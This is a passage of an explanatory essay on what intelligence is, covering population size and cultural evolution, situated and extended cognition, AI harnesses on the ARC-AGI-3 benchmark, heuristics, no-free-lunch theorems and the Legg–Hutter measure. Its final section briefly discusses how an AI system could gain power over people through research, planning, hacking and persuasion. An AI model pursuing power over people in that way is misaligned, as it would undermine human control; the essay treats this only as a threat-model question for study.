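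The dispute is narrower than its tone suggests. In *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), the critics, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, explain that they were objecting to the use of population size to explain patterns in the archaeological record, not denying its relevance to cultural evolution. The defenders expect climate and the usefulness of better tools to matter as well.

### Group size in the laboratory

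Experiments avoid the problem of measuring N, because the experimenter decides who can see whom. In one that Henrich and colleagues cite, Maxime Derex and three co-authors (2013) put volunteers into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game. The players saw how to make a simple tool that earned little and a complex one that earned more but was easy to get wrong. They could then see how well others in their group did and choose whom to copy. Small groups were much more likely to lose the complex tool and settle for the simple one. Larger groups also improved their tools more often.

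Other teams found similar advantages for larger groups in tasks involving knots, jigsaw puzzles and virtual totem poles. These results show that the mechanism can work when people are free to choose whom they learn from. But *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that the experiment by Derex's team tested whether groups could keep a complex technology, not whether larger groups develop increasingly complex ones over time.

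*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite result from an experiment with paper planes. Participants could look at planes made by one, two or four people from the previous generation. Those who saw more planes had access to better ones, but flight distance improved over the generations only when each person saw a single plane. That improvement was about the same as when people worked alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that several planes were too much to hold in mind, so participants copied less selectively.

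Henrich's formula doesn't allow for this, because it has no term for the effort of finding the best person and paying attention to her. If looking at more people makes each of them harder to copy, α rises with N, and the larger group may gain nothing. People in real societies can reduce that effort by asking who the best net-maker is and then spending years with her, whereas the participants had to compare several planes themselves.

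### How much connection is best?

Connections let people learn from more people, but they can also make everyone adopt the same idea too soon. Derex and Boyd demonstrated this problem in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016). Participants in a computer task developed solutions step by step and could follow more than one promising route. In fully connected groups, everyone could see everyone else's progress. Other groups of the same size were divided into partly separate subgroups.

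Members of the fully connected groups copied whoever was ahead, so their solutions soon lost most of their variety. The partly connected groups kept pursuing more approaches and could combine what they had learned from each. They produced complex solutions that the fully connected groups never found.

The result applies most clearly when progress requires combining separate lines of work. Even then, complete isolation would prevent the combinations, so groups do best with some contact but not too much. If there is only one good route, isolation just slows the spread of each improvement. Henrich and Muthukrishna accept that there is an optimal level of connection, but they think most societies in history were below it, because growing populations tend to break up into groups that cooperate less.

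Their example of too much connection is the electric car. Electric cars made up more than a third of American car production in 1900, but almost vanished after Henry Ford's Model T beat them on price and range in 1908. If some part of the country had kept developing them, good electric cars might have arrived sooner. The case shows how an early lead can close off an alternative, but not that electric cars would have succeeded with the batteries of the time.

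Contact between separate groups may also make population size more important than Henrich's formula implies. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models populations that develop their own inventions and then combine them when people migrate. More inventions make more combinations possible, so a small increase in population can produce a disproportionately large increase in inventions. Henrich's formula has diminishing returns because it describes one skill that everyone learns from the best person. Whether each additional person adds more or less than the last therefore depends partly on how many inventions the group can combine.

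### Differences between people

A more diverse group has more ideas to combine. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite work by Winkler and colleagues, who linked American patents to census records from 1880 to 1940. More populous counties produced more patents per person, and the effect was stronger in counties with more varied surnames, which the researchers used as a sign of different family traditions and backgrounds. People with the same surname also patented more in more diverse counties.

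Inventive people may simply have moved to diverse places. To deal with this, the researchers looked at immigration that depended on accidents, such as famines abroad and the routes of new railways. This makes a causal effect more believable, but railways also bring trade and customers, which could encourage invention too. Surnames are also a very indirect measure of how people think.

Diversity can also make it harder for people to understand one another, and so to copy one another faithfully. In the computer simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, populations that already relied on social learning produced cumulative culture under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85% faithful. Populations of mostly individual learners needed almost perfect copying to get started. These figures may be too high, because the modellers deliberately made conditions difficult for social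 learning. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists ways people have made copying more reliable, including language, teaching and breaking a task into simpler steps.

### Do small groups have an IQ?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists describe this pattern with a single general factor. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small groups that worked together for a few hours.

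"Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups" (Woolley et al., 2010) reports two studies in which 699 people worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor explained about 43% of the variation in scores in the first study. The intelligence of a group's members was only weakly related to this factor. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions and when no one dominated the conversation.

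Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from this and later studies and found little support for a general factor, because it explained too little of the variation in performance on many individual tasks.

Christoph Riedl and colleagues then combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). They found a general factor, and the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did, though individual skill still made a difference. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it wasn't an independent check. The case for a group IQ remains weaker than the case that cooperation affects group performance.

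## Is thinking done by a brain, or by a person with tools and surroundings?

Research on collective brains asks how many people can learn from one another. A neighbouring tradition looks at what a person has around her while she thinks, such as price labels, charts, notebooks and colleagues. It contains three claims that are easy to confuse. Situated cognition is the mildest, and holds that people's thinking depends on the setting, tools and activity in which they do it. Distributed cognition holds that a group of people with their instruments can carry out a computation that no member carries out alone. The extended-mind thesis goes furthest, and holds that a tool can be part of someone's mind. (Donna Haraway's "situated knowledge" is a different thesis, about the social position of whoever claims to know something.)

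### Arithmetic in the supermarket

In the early 1980s, the anthropologist Jean Lave ran a project on how adults use arithmetic in daily life. Her colleague Michael Murtaugh followed 25 experienced grocery shoppers around supermarkets in Orange County, California, and the shoppers also took a pencil-and-paper test. Lave's *Introduction* (1985) to a collection of such studies compares the results with those of two other groups.

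| Group | Correct in everyday setting | Correct on a school-like test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supermarket shoppers in California | 98% | 59% |
| Children selling in Brazilian markets | 99% | 74% |
| Dairy warehouse workers in Baltimore | No errors observed | 64% |

An example in Lave (1982), *Arithmetic Procedures In Everyday Situations*, suggests why the shoppers did so well. A woman compared a three-pound bag of spaghetti at $1.79 with a small packet at 59 cents. She assumed the packet weighed a pound and concluded that the big bag saved nothing. Then she noticed that the packet held only 12 ounces, and changed her mind. On paper, she would have had to divide 1.79 by three. In the shop, she started with a likely answer, then repeatedly checked it against the labels and revised it until it fit. Shoppers made plenty of mistakes, but they caught them because the packets were still in front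 of them.

The two sets of scores aren't fully comparable, because shoppers choose which sums to do. Thirteen of them bought 450 items and used arithmetic for only 79, usually after narrowing the choice to two or three products. A shopper can abandon an awkward comparison and buy her usual brand, while someone who skips a test problem loses the mark. But some of the test problems had exactly the same arithmetic properties as problems the shoppers had solved in the supermarket, so the choice of sums probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

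A much larger study in India found a similar pattern. For *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (2025), Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent undercover customers to buy unusual quantities of goods from 201 children working in Kolkata's markets. In each purchase, between 95% and 98% of the children worked out the right amount by their second try. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a standard school test. Reading the problems aloud didn't help, so trouble with written problems can't explain the gap.

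In Delhi, the researchers also tested schoolchildren with little or no experience of selling. These children did better than market children at written division, which 56% of them got right, compared with 15% of market children. But in a pretend market, only 51% to 69% of the schoolchildren found the right amount for a purchase, even with pen, paper and unlimited time. The schoolchildren were about a grade ahead on average, so the groups differed in more than their experience of selling.

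The market children's skill did carry over to some new problems. In Delhi, 88% of the children could still work out the amount due when the researchers changed the price of something the children sold, and 61% could do so for two goods priced in an unfamiliar way. Lave, too, rejected the extreme view that skills belong to one situation only. The findings count against judging a person's general ability from a single test. But they are compatible with the view that all thinking happens in the head and that people think better about familiar problems.

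Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), another founding work on situated cognition, draws on people's struggles with a photocopier. The machine's help system assumed that users were following a plan. Suchman argued that people use plans as rough guides and work out what to do next from what has just happened.

### Fixing a ship's position

Distributed cognition needs a case in which the thinking plainly isn't all in one head. Edwin Hutchins, a scientist at a US Navy research centre in San Diego, found one on the bridge of a ship. In 1984 he began the research for *Cognition in the Wild*, which describes how a navigation team brings a large vessel into port. Near land, up to ten people work together to fix the ship's position, usually every three minutes:

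1. The team chooses three landmarks that appear on the chart.
2. On a signal over the intercom, two sailors on opposite sides of the ship sight the landmarks through a telescopic device and read off the bearing, or compass direction, of each.
3. They report the bearings to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. A plotter sets each bearing on a tool like a protractor and draws a line on the chart through the landmark.

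The ship must lie somewhere on each line, so two lines are enough to give a position. The third is a check. If the three lines nearly meet at a point, the fix is good, but if they form a large triangle, something has gone wrong.

The sailors who take the bearings don't need to know where the ship is, and the plotter, who does know, may not have looked at a single landmark. Surveyors and mapmakers did part of the work long before, by making a chart that lets the plotter draw lines instead of doing trigonometry. Hutchins argues that such a system has different cognitive properties from those of its members. For example, it can catch a misread bearing even though the sailor who misread it can't tell from that bearing alone that it is wrong.

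One navigator could do all these jobs herself if she had time, so the crew's achievement doesn't show that groups can compute things individuals can't. But an observer who wants to explain how the ship finds its way still has to study the whole arrangement. Legg and Hutter could accept this, because their definition allows a crew to count as one agent. The difficulty for the individual-mind picture is practical, since measuring the members separately won't reveal how well the crew navigates. A better intercom might improve the crew's navigation more than a cleverer plotter would.

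### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers claimed that objects outside the head can be part of a person's mind, which Hutchins didn't have to claim about the chart. The paper begins with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the imagination takes about a second. Pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press it to find out whether a shape will fit, using the screen to do something they could have done in their heads.

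From such cases, Clark and Chalmers draw what philosophers call the parity principle. They argue that a process we would readily count as thinking if it happened inside the head is part of the thinking wherever it happens.

Clark and Chalmers apply the same reasoning to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes there. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook plays the role that memory plays for her. If he had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked there instead, although nothing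 inside his skin would be different.

Clark and Chalmers count only some notebooks as part of a person's mind. Otto's qualifies because he relies on it constantly, can consult it easily and automatically trusts what he finds. He also accepted each piece of information when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary. Otto could lose his notebook, but they point out that Inga can also lose access to her memory through drink, sleep or injury.

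The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that something can be coupled to a process without being part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the air in the room warms, but nobody would conclude that the bending extends into the air. Similarly, Otto's thinking may depend on his notebook without extending into it. They also argue that marks on paper mean something only because people have agreed on how to read them, whereas thoughts have meaning without any such agreement.

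Clark replies that the notebook doesn't have to think by itself, any more than a single neuron does. It has to do the right job in a larger system that thinks. As for meaning, he argues that imagining conventional symbols, such as overlapping circles that stand for groups of things, is surely thinking.

The reply shows that the coupling objection doesn't refute the thesis, but it doesn't establish that Otto's notebook does the job of memory. A critic can also use the parity principle against the thesis. If looking up an address isn't remembering when the book is in Otto's pocket, perhaps it wouldn't be remembering if a surgeon put the book in his skull. Whether the principle supports the thesis therefore depends on what one already thinks remembering is.

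*From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* also describes a more cautious position, embedded cognition, according to which people rely heavily on their surroundings but the surroundings are not literally parts of their minds. Both positions predict that Otto will reach the museum with his notebook and get lost without it. We need predictions like this to judge what a person or machine can do, but we don't need to settle where the mind ends.

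### Chatbots as notebooks

Clark applied his view to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that people by nature build thinking systems that include non-biological parts. On this view, working with a chatbot continues what people have long done with pens and books. He also recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning good habits for deciding when to trust such tools.

That advice is hard to combine with the conditions Otto meets. He trusts his notebook automatically, and he wrote everything in it himself. A careful user checks what a chatbot tells her, and it may be something she has never accepted before. By the 1998 conditions, a chatbot would be most clearly part of her mind if she believed it without checking. Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of their conditions for most people, and the same seems true of a chatbot. An assistant that stores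 her own notes and returns them when she needs them would be much closer to Otto's notebook.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose a new category for such cases, "midtended" cognition, which falls between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend into outside tools. For example, a writer might accept a suggested sentence that leads her essay somewhere she hadn't planned to go, and then ask for more in the same direction. The essay then follows her intention only in part, a problem that Otto's notebook doesn't raise.

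All these accounts put a person at the centre. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* considers the reverse, with a machine at the centre and people among the outside resources that extend its abilities. An AI agent already works a little like this when it stops to ask its user a question. It also depends on its harness, the software around the model.

### One model, two scores

Recent tests show how much a harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives the scores of OpenAI's leading model under two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

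ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for models from every company and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's developer built. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. The scores also depended on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

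| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Puzzlingly, with the Standard harness it also did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. One possible reason is that a model without private reasoning puts more of its working into visible notes, which the harness keeps.

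OpenAI had described the underlying problem two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers noticed that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could see its past moves and some brief notes but lost its private reasoning after every move, so it kept having to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the same conclusion.

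A harness that stores and summarises text can't solve a game without a capable model, though even a capable model does much worse when it keeps forgetting its plans. The title of an article on the technology site TNW, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore gives the harness too much credit. The article rightly warned readers against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. But Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two features turned on, although it was playing a different set of games.

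In effect, the Standard harness puts a model in Otto's position, with only its notes to connect one moment to the next. The Provider Adapter gives it something more like Inga's memory. Clark and Chalmers treated the difference between a fast, rich connection to stored information and a slower one as superficial. That may be right about whether Otto has a belief, but at maximum effort Astra scored 36 percentage points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness.

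Which score is fairer depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players also remembered what they had been thinking. ARC Prize tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, that let Astra write and run code. Astra built maze solvers, planners and other tools for particular games. The human players had no such tools, so those results measure the model together with its tools.

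These results support the situated view of what a test measures, but they don't make AI look weaker. A ship's crew takes years to train, and the cassava procedure probably took many generations to develop. But programmers can write a harness quickly and copy it with almost no effort, and Astra made some of its own tools during a game. If ability depends on a model's surroundings, a company may be able to raise it suddenly without training a new model. A test with a poor harness can then seriously underestimate what people will soon be able to do with the same model.

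### Does intelligence need a body?

Some critics of AI have argued that such surroundings aren't enough. From the 1960s onwards, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill depends on having a body and being familiar with a world of practical concerns. Most AI programs at the time followed written rules, and he thought that no one could write this know-how out as rules. In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks built insect-like robots that reacted directly to what they sensed, without first building a detailed internal model of the world. Like Herbert Simon before him, he thought that a simple creature could behave in complicated ways because its environment was complicated. He wanted researchers to start with robots that could cope with the real world and work up to abstract reasoning.

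Language models learned mostly from text, without bodies, yet abstract reasoning is among the things they do best. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture. Astra, run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter harness, needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. These results are very hard to reconcile with the claim that a system needs a body to reason well or learn its way around an unfamiliar environment.

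A follower of Dreyfus could reply that the text came from people with bodies, so the models inherited the results of embodied experience without having any. This is probably true, but if so, a machine can acquire much of what it needs second-hand. Brooks's emphasis on interaction has held up better. Astra had no body, but it learned each game by acting in a small world and seeing what happened.

Mathematics and puzzle games don't test physical skills, such as cooking in a stranger's kitchen, and Dreyfus and Brooks may still be right about those. Unlike ordinary life, the games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize warns that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

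## Can anything be intelligent in every environment?

Experimenting helps players in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but it might hurt them if the rules kept changing. Herbert Simon, who won a Nobel Prize in economics for his work on decision-making, compared rational behaviour to scissors, with what the mind can compute as one blade and the structure of the task as the other. Explaining the behaviour requires looking at both.

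The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls a decision method ecologically rational when it fits its environment, and he built a research programme on this idea. If whole minds also succeed only in environments they fit, anyone who ranks agents by intelligence has to say which environments count.

### One good reason

Gigerenzer's best-known example is a rule called take-the-best. Suppose a woman has to say which of two cities has more inhabitants. She doesn't know the populations, but she knows some yes-or-no facts, or cues, such as whether each city is a capital or has a football team in the top league. She ranks the cues by validity, which is how often a cue points to the larger city when it distinguishes between two cities at all. If she knows of 100 pairs in which only one city has a top team, and that city is the larger one in 80 of them, the validity of the cue is 0.8. She then follows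 three rules:

1. Look at the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
3. Choose the city that has the feature.

If neither city is a capital and only one has a top team, she chooses that one, even if all the remaining cues favour the other.

Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, gives every cue a weight, chosen to fit the known cases as closely as possible, and adds up the weighted cues. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes a comparison of the two methods on 20 data sets, ten of them from a regression textbook. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average and regression used 7.7. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best predicted new ones more accurately. When Gigerenzer's team asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do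 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

To explain the result, Gigerenzer and Brighton use a standard formula for the error of a method that learns from a sample:

Total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the true pattern and the average of what the method learns across many samples from the same source. Variance is how much its conclusions change from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the error that no method can remove.

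London's daily temperatures in 2000 illustrate the trade-off between bias and variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton took random samples of 30 days and fitted polynomials, curves that can bend more often as their degree rises. Higher-degree curves fitted the 30 days better, but curves of degree four best predicted the other days. Simpler curves missed part of the seasonal pattern, and more flexible ones fitted random variation in the sample. In an artificial example where the true pattern had degree three, a curve of degree two predicted better than one of degree ten. The simpler curve could never match the true pattern exactly, but it varied much less between samples.

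Take-the-best works in a similar way. It ignores how the cues depend on one another, which is hard to estimate well from a small sample. A method that has to estimate everything from a few dozen cases can do better by ignoring some of the recorded observations. I. J. Good, who predicted the intelligence explosion, argued in 1967 that leaving such observations unused is irrational. That may be right for an ideal reasoner who starts with suitable beliefs about the world.

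Take-the-best also loses to some competitors. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a version that re-estimates each cue's value after accounting for the earlier ones. Take-the-best lost in an artificial environment where the cues were unrelated to one another, and won in another where every cue was closely tied to the right answer. Researchers also disagree about whether people use such rules. Hilbig and Richter, in *Homo heuristicus outnumbered*, reject the claim that most people do, but a rule can predict well even if nobody uses it.

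How much of this applies to AI depends on the amount of data. Variance usually falls as samples grow, so a language model is much less likely to be misled by chance patterns on subjects that its training text covers well. But some questions have few precedents, such as how governments would react to a new kind of weapon. More computing power doesn't create more past cases, so even a very capable system might have to rely on simple rules for these questions.

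### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a theorem about search methods. Suppose someone is looking for a high value of an unknown function and can check only a few points. If we average over every possible function, giving each the same weight, all methods that never check a point twice do equally well. Researchers call this and related results no-free-lunch theorems.

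For example, a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each of three points in a row can take eight possible forms. A searcher has two tries to find a 1. She can search from left to right or from right to left.

| Values at the three points | Left to right | Right to left | Ever decreases? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 0 0 | Fails | Fails | No |
| 0 0 1 | Fails | Succeeds | No |
| 0 1 0 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Yes |
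| 0 1 1 | Succeeds | Succeeds | No |
| 1 0 0 | Succeeds | Fails | Yes |
| 1 0 1 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Yes |
| 1 1 0 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Yes |
| 1 1 1 | Succeeds | Succeeds | No |

Each method succeeds on six of the eight functions, and no method could do better. Whichever point she tries first, four of the functions have a 1 there. If she finds a 0, she learns nothing about the points she hasn't checked, and two of the remaining four functions have a 1 at whichever point she tries next.

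Now suppose that only functions that never decrease from left to right can occur, which leaves four. Searching from the left succeeds on two of them and searching from the right on three. Searching from the right fails only on the function that contains no 1, so no method can do better on these four.

In 1996, Wolpert proved a similar result for learning. If a learner has to sort things into two classes, and every possible way of sorting them is equally likely to be correct, its average accuracy on examples it hasn't seen is 50%, whatever its method. To beat chance, a learner needs an inductive bias (a preference for some patterns over others) that suits the problems it faces.

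The theorem partly supports critics of the individual-mind picture. No method is best for all conceivable problems, so an agent that does well must owe some of its success to a match with its surroundings. The AI researcher François Chollet used the theorem this way in an essay arguing against an intelligence explosion. But the theorem treats a world in which the sun rises every morning as no more likely than any particular world in which it comes and goes at random. People and machines will only ever face problems from the actual world, and one method can be better than its rivals at all of them.

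Later mathematicians showed that ties require special conditions. According to Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, when the functions in a set are equally likely, all methods tie only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling any function's values among the points always gives a function in the set. The set of four functions that never decrease isn't closed, because shuffling 0 0 1 can give 1 0 0. Of the 255 non-empty sets that the example's eight functions can form, only 15 are closed. With more points, the share of closed sets becomes negligible, and Igel and Toussaint think the problems people care about are unlikely to form a closed set. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), such ties disappear for functions defined on the real numbers, except in a few extreme cases.

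These results show that one method can be better than another, but not that one method can be good at many different things. For that, the problems also have to share some structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems share a tendency to be simple. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. Random data almost never have a short program. If a string of 0s and 1s comes from coin tosses, the chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string could print it is below one in 500,000. Real data sets are usually much easier to compress than random data.

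Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether neural networks prefer simple patterns too:

- They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into a small image, with one pixel for each column. A type of network designed for photographs learned to classify the rows well, although neighbouring pixels had nothing to do with each other.
- They gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, number sequences produced by formulas of different lengths. The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15, for example, comes from a very short one. The probability that the model assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula grew longer, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly.
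- They generated sequences with copies of GPT-2, an older model, before any training, when its adjustable numbers were still random. Even these copies favoured simple, repetitive sequences.

The untrained copies are the strongest evidence, because they can't have learned the preference from human text. So a single type of network may suit many subjects because its inductive bias suits most of the data people collect. But researchers tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern, so their data sets may be more regular than the world in general. Goldblum and colleagues also point to simple problems that transformers, the networks behind most language models, handle badly. Some problems with a repeating, nested structure have short solutions, but a transformer does only a fixed amount of computation for each piece of input and tends to learn unreliable shortcuts instead.

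### A score for all environments

Legg and Hutter had to make a similar assumption about simplicity to turn their definition of intelligence into a number. They wanted to count an agent's success in every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they couldn't give each the same weight. Their measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, described by how it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far.
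- μ is an environment, including whatever earns reward in it.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment's description, in bits.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ means adding up the results for all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
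- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. When an IQ test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, people regard 10 as the intelligent answer, even though a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

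Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would get a very low score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, because it could only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A simple program that remembers which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter weren't sure how people would score, but suggested that they might not do very well compared with some learning algorithms, because human brains specialise in handling information from human senses.

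AIXI, a theoretical agent, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to develop a practical test from Υ in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that this was not straightforward.

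The choice of programming language raises a deeper problem. The length of the shortest program depends on the language, which the theory represents by a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the machine changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter took this as a sign that the choice hardly matters, but an environment's weight depends exponentially on its complexity, so a difference of 100 bits can change the weight by a factor of about 10^30.

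*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. In its example, the agent's first action determines all its later rewards. One action leads to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever, and any other leads to "heaven", where it is 1 forever. For any agent, one can choose a reference machine on which the environment that sends that agent to hell has an extremely short program. That environment then dominates the sum, so the agent scores almost 0, while agents that start with a different action score almost 1.

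Even AIXI can do badly with the wrong reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe one that makes AIXI almost certain it will lose all future reward if it departs from some fixed routine. AIXI then follows the routine for as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so, and because it never tries anything else, it never learns that this belief is false. When its intelligence is measured with an ordinary reference machine, this version of AIXI can score close to the minimum. And for any routine that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives that routine nearly the highest possible score.

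Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, and most people would agree, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One researcher tried to pick out natural machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but the calculation has no solution. Two people who agree on which environments matter can still compare agents, so this result doesn't make all comparisons of intelligence arbitrary. But mathematics alone can't supply the list of environments, so someone has to choose it, and that choice can reverse the ranking of agents.

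### LeCun and Hassabis

This dispute reached a wider public in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". Fast Company (2025) reported his argument that people feel general only because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to solve. He gave chess as an example, saying that people are bad at it because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in Paris in which he called the term a misnomer because human intelligence is quite specialised.

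The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both LeCun's view and the reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Because human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, he also thought it more remarkable that people had invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

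LeCun and three co-authors answered two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but argue that it wouldn't matter if they were, because people's limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human chess player ever, is good only by human standards, because it isn't hard to write a program that beats him.

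Each side has chosen a standard that supports its own answer. A laptop can also run any program given enough time and memory, so the ability Hassabis describes is a poor measure of how intelligent something is. Nearly all the possible problems that people can't handle are random ones that no learner could handle, so failing at them isn't a weakness that a rival could exploit. Chess is much better evidence for LeCun, because it has a structure that machines can use and people can't.

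Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that specialised systems will outperform general ones. Given limited resources, they expect a system that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry to be worse at each than a specialist. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Goldblum and colleagues think people should not use these theorems to decide how to build models. Learning one task can help or hinder another, so the disagreement is about how much structure different tasks share, which the theorems can't determine.

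Goldfeder and colleagues also allow an exception to the argument for specialists, which is that a broad system could match a specialist if it contained specialised parts. Some large models already send different inputs to different parts of the network. An AI agent could also run AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape. So even if specialists are best at every task, one system could still contain or use all of them.

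Hassabis and LeCun agreed on more than their exchange suggested. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 both doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis said existing systems were "nowhere near" it. They spoke more than seven months before OpenAI released Astra. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence against a strong version of LeCun's view, in which language models can't adapt to new problems, but they don't show that Astra can adapt to every kind of problem.

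### How general would a dangerous system have to be?

People in this debate mix up three kinds of ability. A universally intelligent system would do well in all computable environments. A general system, in Hassabis's sense, could learn any computable task with unlimited resources. A system with broader-than-human ability would outperform people at more of the tasks that matter in the real world, with the time and data available.

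The risk argument requires only that a system have broader abilities than people, and perhaps not even that. Good and Bostrom both defined their machines by comparison with people, not by performance on all possible problems. To gain power over people, a system would have to be better than they are at things like research, planning, hacking and persuasion, but it could be bad at cooking or predicting random numbers. The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out such a system, just as they don't rule out people, who can do far more than chimpanzees in the same world.

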